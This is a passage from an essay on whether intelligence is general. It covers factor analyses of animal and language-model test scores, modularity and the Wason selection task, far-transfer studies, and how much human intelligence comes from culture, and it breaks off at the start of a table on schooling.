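Alexander extends his argument to animals by pointing out that humans outscore chimpanzees, cows and fish on both sections of the SAT. This is weak evidence for a general ability, because any two tasks that only humans can do, such as opening a tin and playing the violin, will correlate across a group that mixes species. Comparing members of the same species avoids this problem.

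Tests on animals often produce a general factor. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac cite similar findings in orangutans, dogs and deer. But when Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children in 2010, they found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, with no single factor covering all the tasks.

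Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to confirm that the factor measured general intelligence. One difficulty is that a bold or hungry mouse may do better in every maze than a timid or well-fed one. Krakauer notes that the argument over correlation and causation in human intelligence now extends to other species. The rival explanations also apply to other species, since a mouse can use the same processes in different tasks, and its abilities can help one another develop.

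### Language models

Some psychologists want AI researchers to use "general intelligence" in the psychologists' sense. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes artificial general intelligence as the variance shared by AI systems' scores on different tasks. Oddly, a group of very weak systems could then show general intelligence, if the systems that did better on one task also tended to do better on the others. This definition also makes general intelligence a property of the group, so we could not tell whether a single system had it by testing only that system.

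By this definition, large language models have general intelligence, and the factor is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed those too similar to one another, which left 591. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had also expected four smaller factors but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

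Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error. All 12 tests used text, and some were almost interchangeable. Scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on questions about health. Ilić and Gignac still think the tests were varied enough to suggest a general capability. They leave open whether it is intelligence or only achievement, meaning success at things the models were trained to do.

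Most other studies also find one dominant factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early exception, found three factors in a sample of only 29 models. The largest was comprehension, according to a later review, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both found a single factor in scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers.

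| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 65.6% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% (principal component) |
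| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79.4% (principal component) |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because the studies calculated them differently. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding when to stop extracting them. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) that used more permissive rules and found eight factors.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed answers to individual questions, rather than total scores, from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A general factor together with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted the answers better than a general factor alone. They also warn that many of the models are modified copies of a few originals. The sample therefore has fewer independent cases than its size suggests, and it may not represent models in general.

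### Scale, release date and training data

If we gave the same reading and arithmetic tests to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Shoe size would also correlate with both. Samples of language models have the same problem because they mix small, old models with large, new ones.

Model size explains part of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in scores to size. Zhu describes another 2026 study, by Kearns, in which adjusting for scale lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average in people.

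Developers rarely publish the size of the newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. When he extracted three factors, adjusting for date lowered the first one's share of their common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. In Krakauer's smaller sample, removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Scale and date therefore explain much of the general factor in language models, but not all of it.

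Krakauer thinks the factor has started to weaken as developers specialise. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks, compared with 77% among those released in the following six months. But each figure comes from only seven models. Zhu's snapshot from July 2026 is much larger and still has one dominant factor. However, it uses different benchmarks, so we can't tell from it whether the factor has weakened.

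Shared training data is another possible cause of the correlations, because developers train most models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. If the same collection covers law, medicine and algebra, a model that absorbs more of it will improve in all three. People who spend longer at school may likewise improve in every subject taught there. The correlations would come from differences in how much each model absorbs, since data that is the same for every model cannot explain why some do better than others.

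Krakauer raises this possibility but does not test it, and Ilić and Gignac did not have enough information about how the models were trained. A good test would compare models of the same size and age that had learned from different mixtures of text. If the correlations mostly disappeared, they would come from the training data rather than from anything general in how the models work. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds that a leaderboard seems to rank models on one characteristic, but cautions against treating such a statistical factor as a cause.

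A single number loses some information even about existing benchmarks. Zhu held back one benchmark at a time and tried to predict it from the others. With the linear methods that worked best, three factors predicted scores better than one did, even though the usual statistical rules had identified only one. The improvement was modest, and with methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three.

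### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should not rank AI systems on a single scale. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the achievement of goals across environments, but they see no correct way to list and weight the many possible goals and environments. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible one would give a very different result.

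Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and failures in ways that people do not expect. One of their examples is an image classifier that names the wrong object after someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that it responds consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

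The same reasoning applies to success. A person who does well on an IQ test will probably do well at many other things, because those abilities correlate in people. We cannot assume the same of a language model. Current models can score above the human average on such tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. This is their best point, and it follows from what g is, since a correlation found in one population may not hold in another.

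Other parts of the case are weaker. The case relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, but an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 is not poor. Some comparisons are also possible without a correct weighting of tasks. Einstein does at least as well as a toddler on almost every task we care about, so he ranks higher under almost any weighting of those tasks. The same is true of GPT-4 compared with its much weaker predecessor, GPT-2.

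Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate strongly among language models taking written tests, so a single score loses less there than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. But these are similar systems taking similar tests. If the two are right, the general factor should shrink when researchers add tests of vision and movement, or include systems such as self-driving cars. Zhu's main analysis could not show this because he left out the only benchmark that used images. He did so because including it would have removed about a third of the models with complete scores.

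## Is the human mind a general learner or a set of specialised abilities?

The g factor doesn't settle whether each person handles problems with one general learner or with many specialised parts, which psychologists often call modules. In the strict sense that the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word in 1983, a module typically handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and uses little of the information held elsewhere in the mind. *Modularity in cognition* points out that evolutionary psychologists usually use the word more loosely, for any part with a specialised function. Someone can therefore believe that the mind has many modules in the loose sense but hardly any in the strict sense.

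### No single standard of success

Evolutionary psychology explains mental abilities as adaptations to the lives of ancestral hunter-gatherers. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved.

Their first reason is that trial-and-error learning needs a way to recognise errors, and an error in one part of life may be the right thing to do in another. Having children with close relatives is a mistake in evolutionary terms, but a learner who responded by avoiding relatives altogether would also stop helping them, which is another mistake. Similarly, the preferences that guide someone to nutritious food could not guide them to a good mate.

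They also argue that a learner would need to know things that nobody can observe in one lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help relatives can spread only if it keeps to this condition:

C < r × B

Here C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both measured by their effect on reproduction, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for a full brother or sister). Suppose helping her brother would cost a woman 3 and bring him 4. Half of 4 is 2, which is less than 3, so she should not help. Her brother should still press her to help, because a cost of 3 to her counts as only 1.5 to him. Their mother is equally related to both, so she compares 3 with 4 and should also press her daughter to help. A girl who learned from her family how much to help would learn the wrong amount, and she could not correct it, because she would never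 see the effects on later generations.

The last reason is that a mind with no assumptions has too much to consider. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already ten billion plans.

Cosmides and Tooby expect specialised mechanisms to do better than a general one, even where the general one could cope. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. If they used a single call for all three, the monkeys that heard it would not know whether to climb a tree, look up or search the grass.

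These are good arguments against a blank mind, but they leave room for a general learner. The point about errors concerns goals. A person could recognise through hunger, disgust or affection that something has gone wrong, and use the same ability to learn and plan in each case, just as one map of a town helps people find both food and their relatives. The other two points show that a learner needs priors, but it can still revise them. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, provided they are embedded among specialised ones.

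### Catching cheaters with four cards

The best-known experiments on the question use the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The answer is A and 5, because only an A without a 2 would break the rule. Turning over the 2 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter behind it. More than 80% of people get this wrong, usually by choosing A and 2 or just A.

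They do much better with some other rules. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of participants in a 1982 study were right when they imagined being police officers checking that everyone drinking beer in a bar was old enough. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained such results by an evolved ability to reason about exchanges, and in particular to detect cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. In one of her versions, men in an imaginary tribe may eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if they have a facial tattoo. Most participants correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, although the rule was new to them.

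Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, report that 5–30% of people solve the task when the rule merely describes something, compared with 65–80% when breaking it means cheating. They then made small changes to the task to see which affected performance. The first four versions below used a made-up tribal law that people must tie a piece of red rock around their ankle when doing something. The other three used a rule that only pupils who live in a certain town may attend its excellent school, and participants had to check the work of volunteers who assigned the places. Each participant saw only one version, and each version had 25–34 participants.

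| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rock needed when going out at night | 80% |
| Rock needed when staying home at night | 52% |
| Rock needed when taking out the garbage | 44% |
| The same garbage rule, but the rock protects against a danger | 72% |
| School places: mothers who might cheat for their own children | 68% |
| School places: volunteers who want to cause trouble | 45% |
| School places: absent-minded volunteers who might slip up | 27% |

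The logic is the same in every version, so people are not simply applying a general rule of logic. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the mind looks for cheaters only when someone could gain by breaking the rule on purpose. They attribute people's good performance on the dangerous garbage version to a separate ability to notice when people are taking risks.

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, had already proposed another explanation for such results. Participants have to understand the story before they can look for cheaters, and understanding it makes some cards seem more relevant than others. If so, the right story should help even when nobody can cheat. In one of their versions, a prince boasts that his free-market country has no serious economic problems because everyone of working age has a job. The obvious exception is an unemployed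 person, and 70% of participants chose the right cards. Only 25% did when the prince said that everyone over 65 was without a job. The exception there is someone over 65 with a job, which is not a familiar type of person.

They also object that some experiments asked participants directly which cards might show a cheater, which makes it a task of sorting things into categories. When Sperber and Girotto asked such questions, 68% of participants correctly picked out the possible cheaters, 73% the possible gliders, and 91% the possible members of a made-up category, food that is not Italian.

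The ankle and school experiments avoid this second problem, because participants were asked only about broken rules. The first explanation could still account for their results, since a reader has more reason to care about scheming mothers than about forgetful volunteers. Another rival explanation doesn't assume that the mind treats cheating specially. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, describes how Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Phil Johnson-Laird analysed 228 experiments and found support for a theory in which intuition leads people to cards that match the rule, and deliberation leads them to possible counterexamples.

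The existence of a cheater-detecting module is therefore unproven. But Sperber and Girotto still attribute the results to an evolved module, one for understanding what other people mean, rather than to a general reasoner. Either way, the task tests what people do unprompted. Most people who get it wrong can follow the explanation of why the answer is A and 5, and logicians have worked out rules of inference that apply to any subject.

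### Easy tasks, hard tasks and chess

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play board games well but very hard to make them see and move as well as a small child, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because evolution had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but had worked on abstract thought only very briefly. Goldfeder and colleagues take the paradox to show that human generality is an illusion, because people find tasks easy when their ancestors needed them for survival.

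The paradox is good evidence that seeing and walking depend on highly specialised machinery, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the mind does. If people had only specialised abilities, we would expect them to be unable to learn algebra. Instead they learn it slowly and with effort, as a general learner with few useful priors would.

Goldfeder and colleagues also develop LeCun's complaint about chess into an argument:

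1. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, represents the most that human adaptation to chess can achieve.
2. It is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than Carlsen.
3. So people are bad at chess, and Carlsen seems good only because we compare him with other people.
4. So human adaptation is not general, since there are tasks that people cannot learn to do at a high level.

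The first two steps are reasonable. The conclusion depends on what "a high level" means. If it means the level of the best program, people lose abilities whenever programs improve. They would have been good at chess in 1980 and bad at it today, even though today's best players are probably stronger. If it means the level needed to play a sensible game, millions of people have reached it and no octopus has. The argument shows people have a low ceiling at chess, but generality is mainly about how many different things they can learn. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts the low ceiling and still calls people far more general than a chess program.

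### Flying, diving and walking on the Moon

The same page argues for a general learner by comparing people with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. People have flown faster and gone deeper in vehicles they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. People could not have evolved a special ability to build aircraft or submarines, so they must have learned to build them using abilities that evolved for something else.

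In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky uses the Moon in a similar way. People have walked there and octopuses have not, which he takes as evidence that the problem a human brain solves is much more general than the problem of being an octopus. (The astronauts also had a great deal of help from other people.)

Cosmides and Tooby answer this by pointing out that a toaster makes a good paperweight, but only because its parts happen to be heavy. In the same way, chess and university statistics may draw on a mixture of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, and they note that people's performance at such things is "generally poor and uneven". This is a plausible account of where the abilities came from. But a toaster has only a few accidental uses. If it could also be taught to navigate, do algebra and design appliances, calling each new use a side effect would not explain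 why it was so adaptable.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam strengthened by a honeycomb inside. Neither animal can borrow the other's idea. This suggests that an account of human intelligence should explain, among other things, how people combine knowledge from unrelated subjects.

It is not obvious how evolution could produce such an ability, because natural selection works on conditions that recur over many generations, and a new problem has not occurred before. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argues that problems which look new still have familiar abstract features. Causes precede effects in hunting, cooking and rocketry alike. Similar things tend to behave similarly, and some events regularly occur together. These relations have recurred throughout evolution, so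 selection could build mechanisms for using them. He thinks general intelligence emerges from a collection of such mechanisms, each specialised for a relation rather than a subject. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively suggests that several related selection pressures acting together could also produce fairly general mechanisms, and that there may often be no sharp line between general and specialised ones.

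The immune system shows how blurred the line between general and specialised can be. Cosmides and Tooby list it among the body's specialised organs, and rightly, because it only fights infection. But it can make antibodies against synthetic chemicals that did not exist until recently. It shuffles pieces of genes to produce an enormous variety of antibodies, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit. This system could evolve because new germs kept appearing, whichever germs they were.

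### Narrow senses, open reasoning

Fodor thought that the mind has both general and specialised parts, and that perception and language comprehension are modular. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, a line with arrowheads pointing outwards looks shorter than an equally long line with arrowheads pointing inwards. One line still looks shorter to people who have measured both and know they are equal, so this knowledge does not reach the part of the mind that judges length.

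Fodor argued that deciding what to believe cannot be sealed off in this way, because anything a person knows might be relevant. Someone wondering why the milk has gone sour may think of last night's power cut, a neighbour who borrowed the fridge shelf, or the chemistry of bacteria. Fodor concluded that central reasoning is not modular, so generality might be found there. He was pessimistic about explaining how such reasoning works, though, because a process that can draw on everything is very hard to study.

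In a 2017 essay, Chollet imagines putting a newly created human brain into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts that it would learn to use its eight arms or survive more than a few days. A human brain comes prepared for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks, and eyes that stay fixed on an object while the head moves. Chollet thinks human intelligence needs these preconceptions even to begin controlling a human body.

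Yudkowsky replies that people could still learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, and he distinguishes motor control from the deliberate learning that already lets people drive cars and fly planes. He also expects that if people had sometimes been born into randomly shaped bodies, evolution would have given them brain areas for movement that could adapt.

This is a good reply if the question is what an adult can learn. But Yudkowsky's operators grew up in bodies that suited their brains, while Chollet's newborn has no such history and might never develop the deliberate learning it would need to compensate. The preconceptions may still be less rigid than Chollet suggests, since people born without arms often learn to eat, write and even drive with their feet. An octopus's body is a much greater change, though, and nobody knows how well a human brain could adapt to it.

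### Does practice carry over?

If the mind relied on a single faculty that grew stronger with use, practising one demanding task should improve performance on others. Psychologists call this far transfer when the tasks are very different.

In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported an experiment with a student who could at first remember about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could remember 79. He was a keen runner and had started to remember groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for a mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could still remember only about six. He had learned an effective way to remember numbers, but his memory capacity had apparently not changed.

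Larger studies have looked at whether chess, music or memory training makes children or adults better at other things. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. An effect of that size would put the average trained child ahead of about 63% of untrained children.

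However, almost none of those studies compared chess with another new activity. Children who get an enthusiastic chess teacher may do better because of the attention or because they expect to improve. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, which does something equally new and engaging. In another study from 2016, John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 English primary schools to have chess lessons or carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the researchers found no effect on mathematics.

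The results for music and memory training depend in the same way on how well the studies were designed. In 2020, Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies of music training. The effect was about 0.2 in studies that had neither random assignment nor an active control group, and about zero once they accounted for design quality. In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues reported an average gain in reasoning of 0.24 from one popular kind of memory training. A year later, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on memory training more broadly. They found that people improved at similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence of far transfer in comparisons with active control groups.

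So the mind probably doesn't work like a muscle, but people may still be general learners. Installing a spreadsheet does not make a computer better at chess, yet the same computer can also run a chess program. Someone who spends a year on chess and gets no better at the violin may likewise still be able to learn the violin. Far-transfer studies test how much practising one skill improves another that people haven't practised. To test the range of human learning, we would have to see how many new skills people can acquire with practice.

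### An archipelago of experts

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) argues that human intelligence consists mostly of narrow expertise, and that a large enough collection of narrow experts would therefore count as general intelligence. Kilov is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law, one idea that physicists use for gravity, electric charge and sound. They contrast this with a vast set of calculators that each do one job.

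Kilov gives many examples of how narrow expertise can be. Experienced surgeons did no better than less experienced ones on a keyhole surgery simulator, unless they had used that simulator before. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at *Where's Waldo?* Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt, as it did for the better bridge players when researchers changed the rules of the game.

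He also cites experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak from 1980. Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of his army along different roads. In one experiment, only 3 out of 15 solved the tumour problem when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another, all the participants who were told to use the story solved it.

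Kilov argues that experts seem flexible because they know so many patterns. A case that looks new to an observer may be familiar to the expert. He accepts that some scientists use one principle in many fields, but suggests that repeated breakthroughs may be partly luck. If 10,000 people each toss a coin twenty times, some will get at least fifteen heads and may seem to have a talent for it. (Kilov puts the number at about ten, but it would be about 200, which helps his case.) One study he relies on found that a scientist's most influential paper can come at any point in a career, which fits this idea. But the study also found lasting differences between scientists in how influential their papers tend to be, which luck alone would not produce.

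Kilov's argument is convincing on one point. If we count surgeons and chess masters as intelligent, we can't refuse to call a machine intelligent just because its skills rest on a huge store of patterns. Whether the machine is general depends on how it handles a task that none of its experts covers. People can become experts in something new, as the first radiologists and programmers did. To do the same, a fixed collection of experts, however large, would need some way to add new ones, and that would be a general learner in the sense that matters here. Kilov's evidence is mostly about the skills people end up with, and little of it concerns how they acquire them.

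A collection of specialised parts also needs some way to connect them. A NAND gate, for example, is a tiny circuit with two inputs that gives 0 if both are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Engineers can build an entire computer by wiring NAND gates together correctly, but without connections each gate can compute only that one function. Similarly, a mind made of specialised parts can be general as a whole, provided the parts can use one another's results in new combinations.

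Human minds meet this condition to some extent. The imagined dam with a honeycomb inside and every use of geometry in surgery or music in advertising are such combinations. But people often miss connections that are easy to make once someone mentions them. Without help, most of Gick and Holyoak's participants who knew the fortress story did not apply it to the tumour, but a single hint from another person was usually enough.

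## How much of human intelligence comes from other people

Apart from the hint, the people who solved the tumour problem had learned almost everything they used from others, including the idea that rays can destroy tissue. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Cecilia Heyes, and Chollet all argue that much of what looks like one person's intelligence is learned from others. This claim has three versions, with different implications for whether human intelligence is general.

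- Culture supplies knowledge. Tomasello and Henrich stress cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Each person could still be a general learner who starts with excellent notes.

- Culture builds thinking skills. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that children get ways of thinking from other people, as well as things to think about. Reading is the clearest case, because writing is too recent for people to have evolved a special ability for it. She extends the claim to imitation, language and understanding other minds, which is much more controversial. If she is right, people partly learn how to be general learners.

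- The intelligence belongs to the group. Henrich calls a society a "collective brain", and Chollet, in the essay that MIRI quotes, describes brains as "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". Asking how general one person is would then be like asking how well one violinist plays a symphony.

### Explorers without local knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich looks at explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were starving at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later made their own nardoo flour and ate several pounds a day, but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it probably made it safe. Burke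 and Wills died, but King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

Some foods harm people too slowly for anyone to learn from the effects. Bitter manioc, a staple root for many people in the Amazon, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia grate it, wash it and leave it for days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a clever cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong until years later.

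Henrich concludes that people can pass on a technique successfully without knowing why it works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that this is true only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows the reason for each step is much better able to adapt.

These cases show that people depend on knowledge they could not have worked out in time. They are weaker evidence about how well people learn, because the men at Cooper Creek had only a few weeks and still managed to make flour from an unfamiliar plant. Henrich's other well-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845, in which all 129 men died in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit families lived. But such a large party might have starved there even with Inuit skills.

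People can also reinvent some technology without help. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* describes an experiment in which people with no experience of stone tools worked out early techniques for making sharp stone flakes. The researchers conclude that the oldest stone tools are no longer clear evidence that their makers learned from one another.

### Tasmania and the size of the group

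Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with fewer and simpler tools than people on the mainland had. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that later generations stopped doing both.

The islanders and the mainlanders descended from the same population, so Henrich looked for an explanation in the size of the group rather than in people's brains. In the model he published in 2004, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so occasionally someone surpasses the original. With N learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

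−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement. Skill grows if the group's size, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if N is smaller. If α is 7 times β, about 616 people are enough to maintain the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is 9 times β, it takes about 4,550 people, so a population of 4,000 would slowly lose it.

Other researchers have challenged both the model and its use for Tasmania. In 2006, Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. They may therefore have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them, not because they forgot how to make them. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological evidence does not support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. They also doubted that people in small societies usually learn from the best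 expert rather than from their parents. In support of the model, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, but they compared only ten societies.

Tasmania is a single case, so we cannot tell from it whether small groups generally lose skills. But people with the same kind of brain clearly had very different tools on the two sides of the strait, which fits the version of the claim that concerns knowledge.

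### A wheel that improved

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested more directly whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. They asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could set to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. There were 14 chains.

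On their last attempt, the first students in the chains had wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, close to the maximum of about 154. To measure understanding, the researchers then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students scored 4.60 on average and the fifth scored 4.47, so understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

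In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel is faster if its weights are close to the hub or if its centre of mass starts high. Students who inherited a theory about one of these causes understood that cause better and the other one worse. They had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to discover the other cause.

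Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, accepted its result but not the strongest reading of it. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he pointed out that the students had some understanding of the wheel, even if it was imperfect. They did not choose settings at random, and they avoided those that would have made the wheel slower in every way.

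Two other groups have repeated the experiment. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon concluded that people's own reasoning about physical objects is important for improving technology, according to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024). Högberg and colleagues then tested 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the ten pairs were again unrelated to wheel speed, but people's written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. The researchers consider the test with pairs flawed because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

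The Gothenburg result does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read someone else's theory, so theories could improve by accumulation just as wheels did, and people who already had a fast wheel could describe one more easily.

The original experiment may also not demonstrate cumulative culture, because Derex and colleagues did not give any student all 25 attempts. We therefore do not know whether one person could have done as well as a chain of students.

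Outside the laboratory, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza hunters of Tanzania about how changes to a bow affect the way it works. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that hunters get better at making bows as they age but do not gain causal knowledge. The researchers also found no evidence that those who understood more made better bows. But Boyd says the hunters do have a partial understanding. Based on a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* credits causal reasoning for people's ability to make and improve baskets without teaching. A technology can therefore improve without anyone fully understanding it, but people probably still need some understanding to decide what to try.

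### What a young child can do that an ape cannot

If culture explains so much, we still need to know why apes have not built one like ours. One possibility is that people simply have more general intelligence, in which case children should outperform apes at every kind of task. Another is that people have special skills for learning from others, and that most of their other advantages develop later through what they learn. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these explanations on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. The average scores were as follows:

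| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and understanding intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the three physical scales, but the children scored much higher on the three social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong evidence that humans have specialized social skills, but no evidence that they have higher general intelligence.

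But the tie on causality is misleading, because the children did better on three of the four tasks, including one that involved using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. The children averaged 80% on those three tasks and the chimpanzees 63%. The fourth task was a single attempt to get a reward with a stick, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind.

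Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes in such studies differ in more than species. The children were all about two years old, while the apes were between 3 and 21. The children lived in families, where people point at things every day, and the apes lived in sanctuaries. Researchers also recruited and tested the two groups in different ways, and tested them in different places. Herrmann and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with people, and some apes faced the experimenter through the same kind of plastic window as the children.

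Upbringing seems to matter. Leavens and colleagues describe an earlier study of pointing in which the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that chimpanzees from poor early surroundings were worse as adults at reversing a learned choice, even though they had lived in the same place as the other chimpanzees for six years. If upbringing explains part of the gap between children and apes, we can be less sure that children are born with special social skills, but we have more reason to think that intelligence depends on surroundings in both apes and people.

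The physical tasks may also be too crude to detect differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes giving the same tests to baboons and macaques, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds. If monkeys and ravens can match apes, a tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that they have equal general ability.

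### School and the long rise in test scores

Schooling offers a more direct test of whether culture builds thinking skills. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from three kinds of study that try to avoid this problem:

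| How the studies compared people | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|
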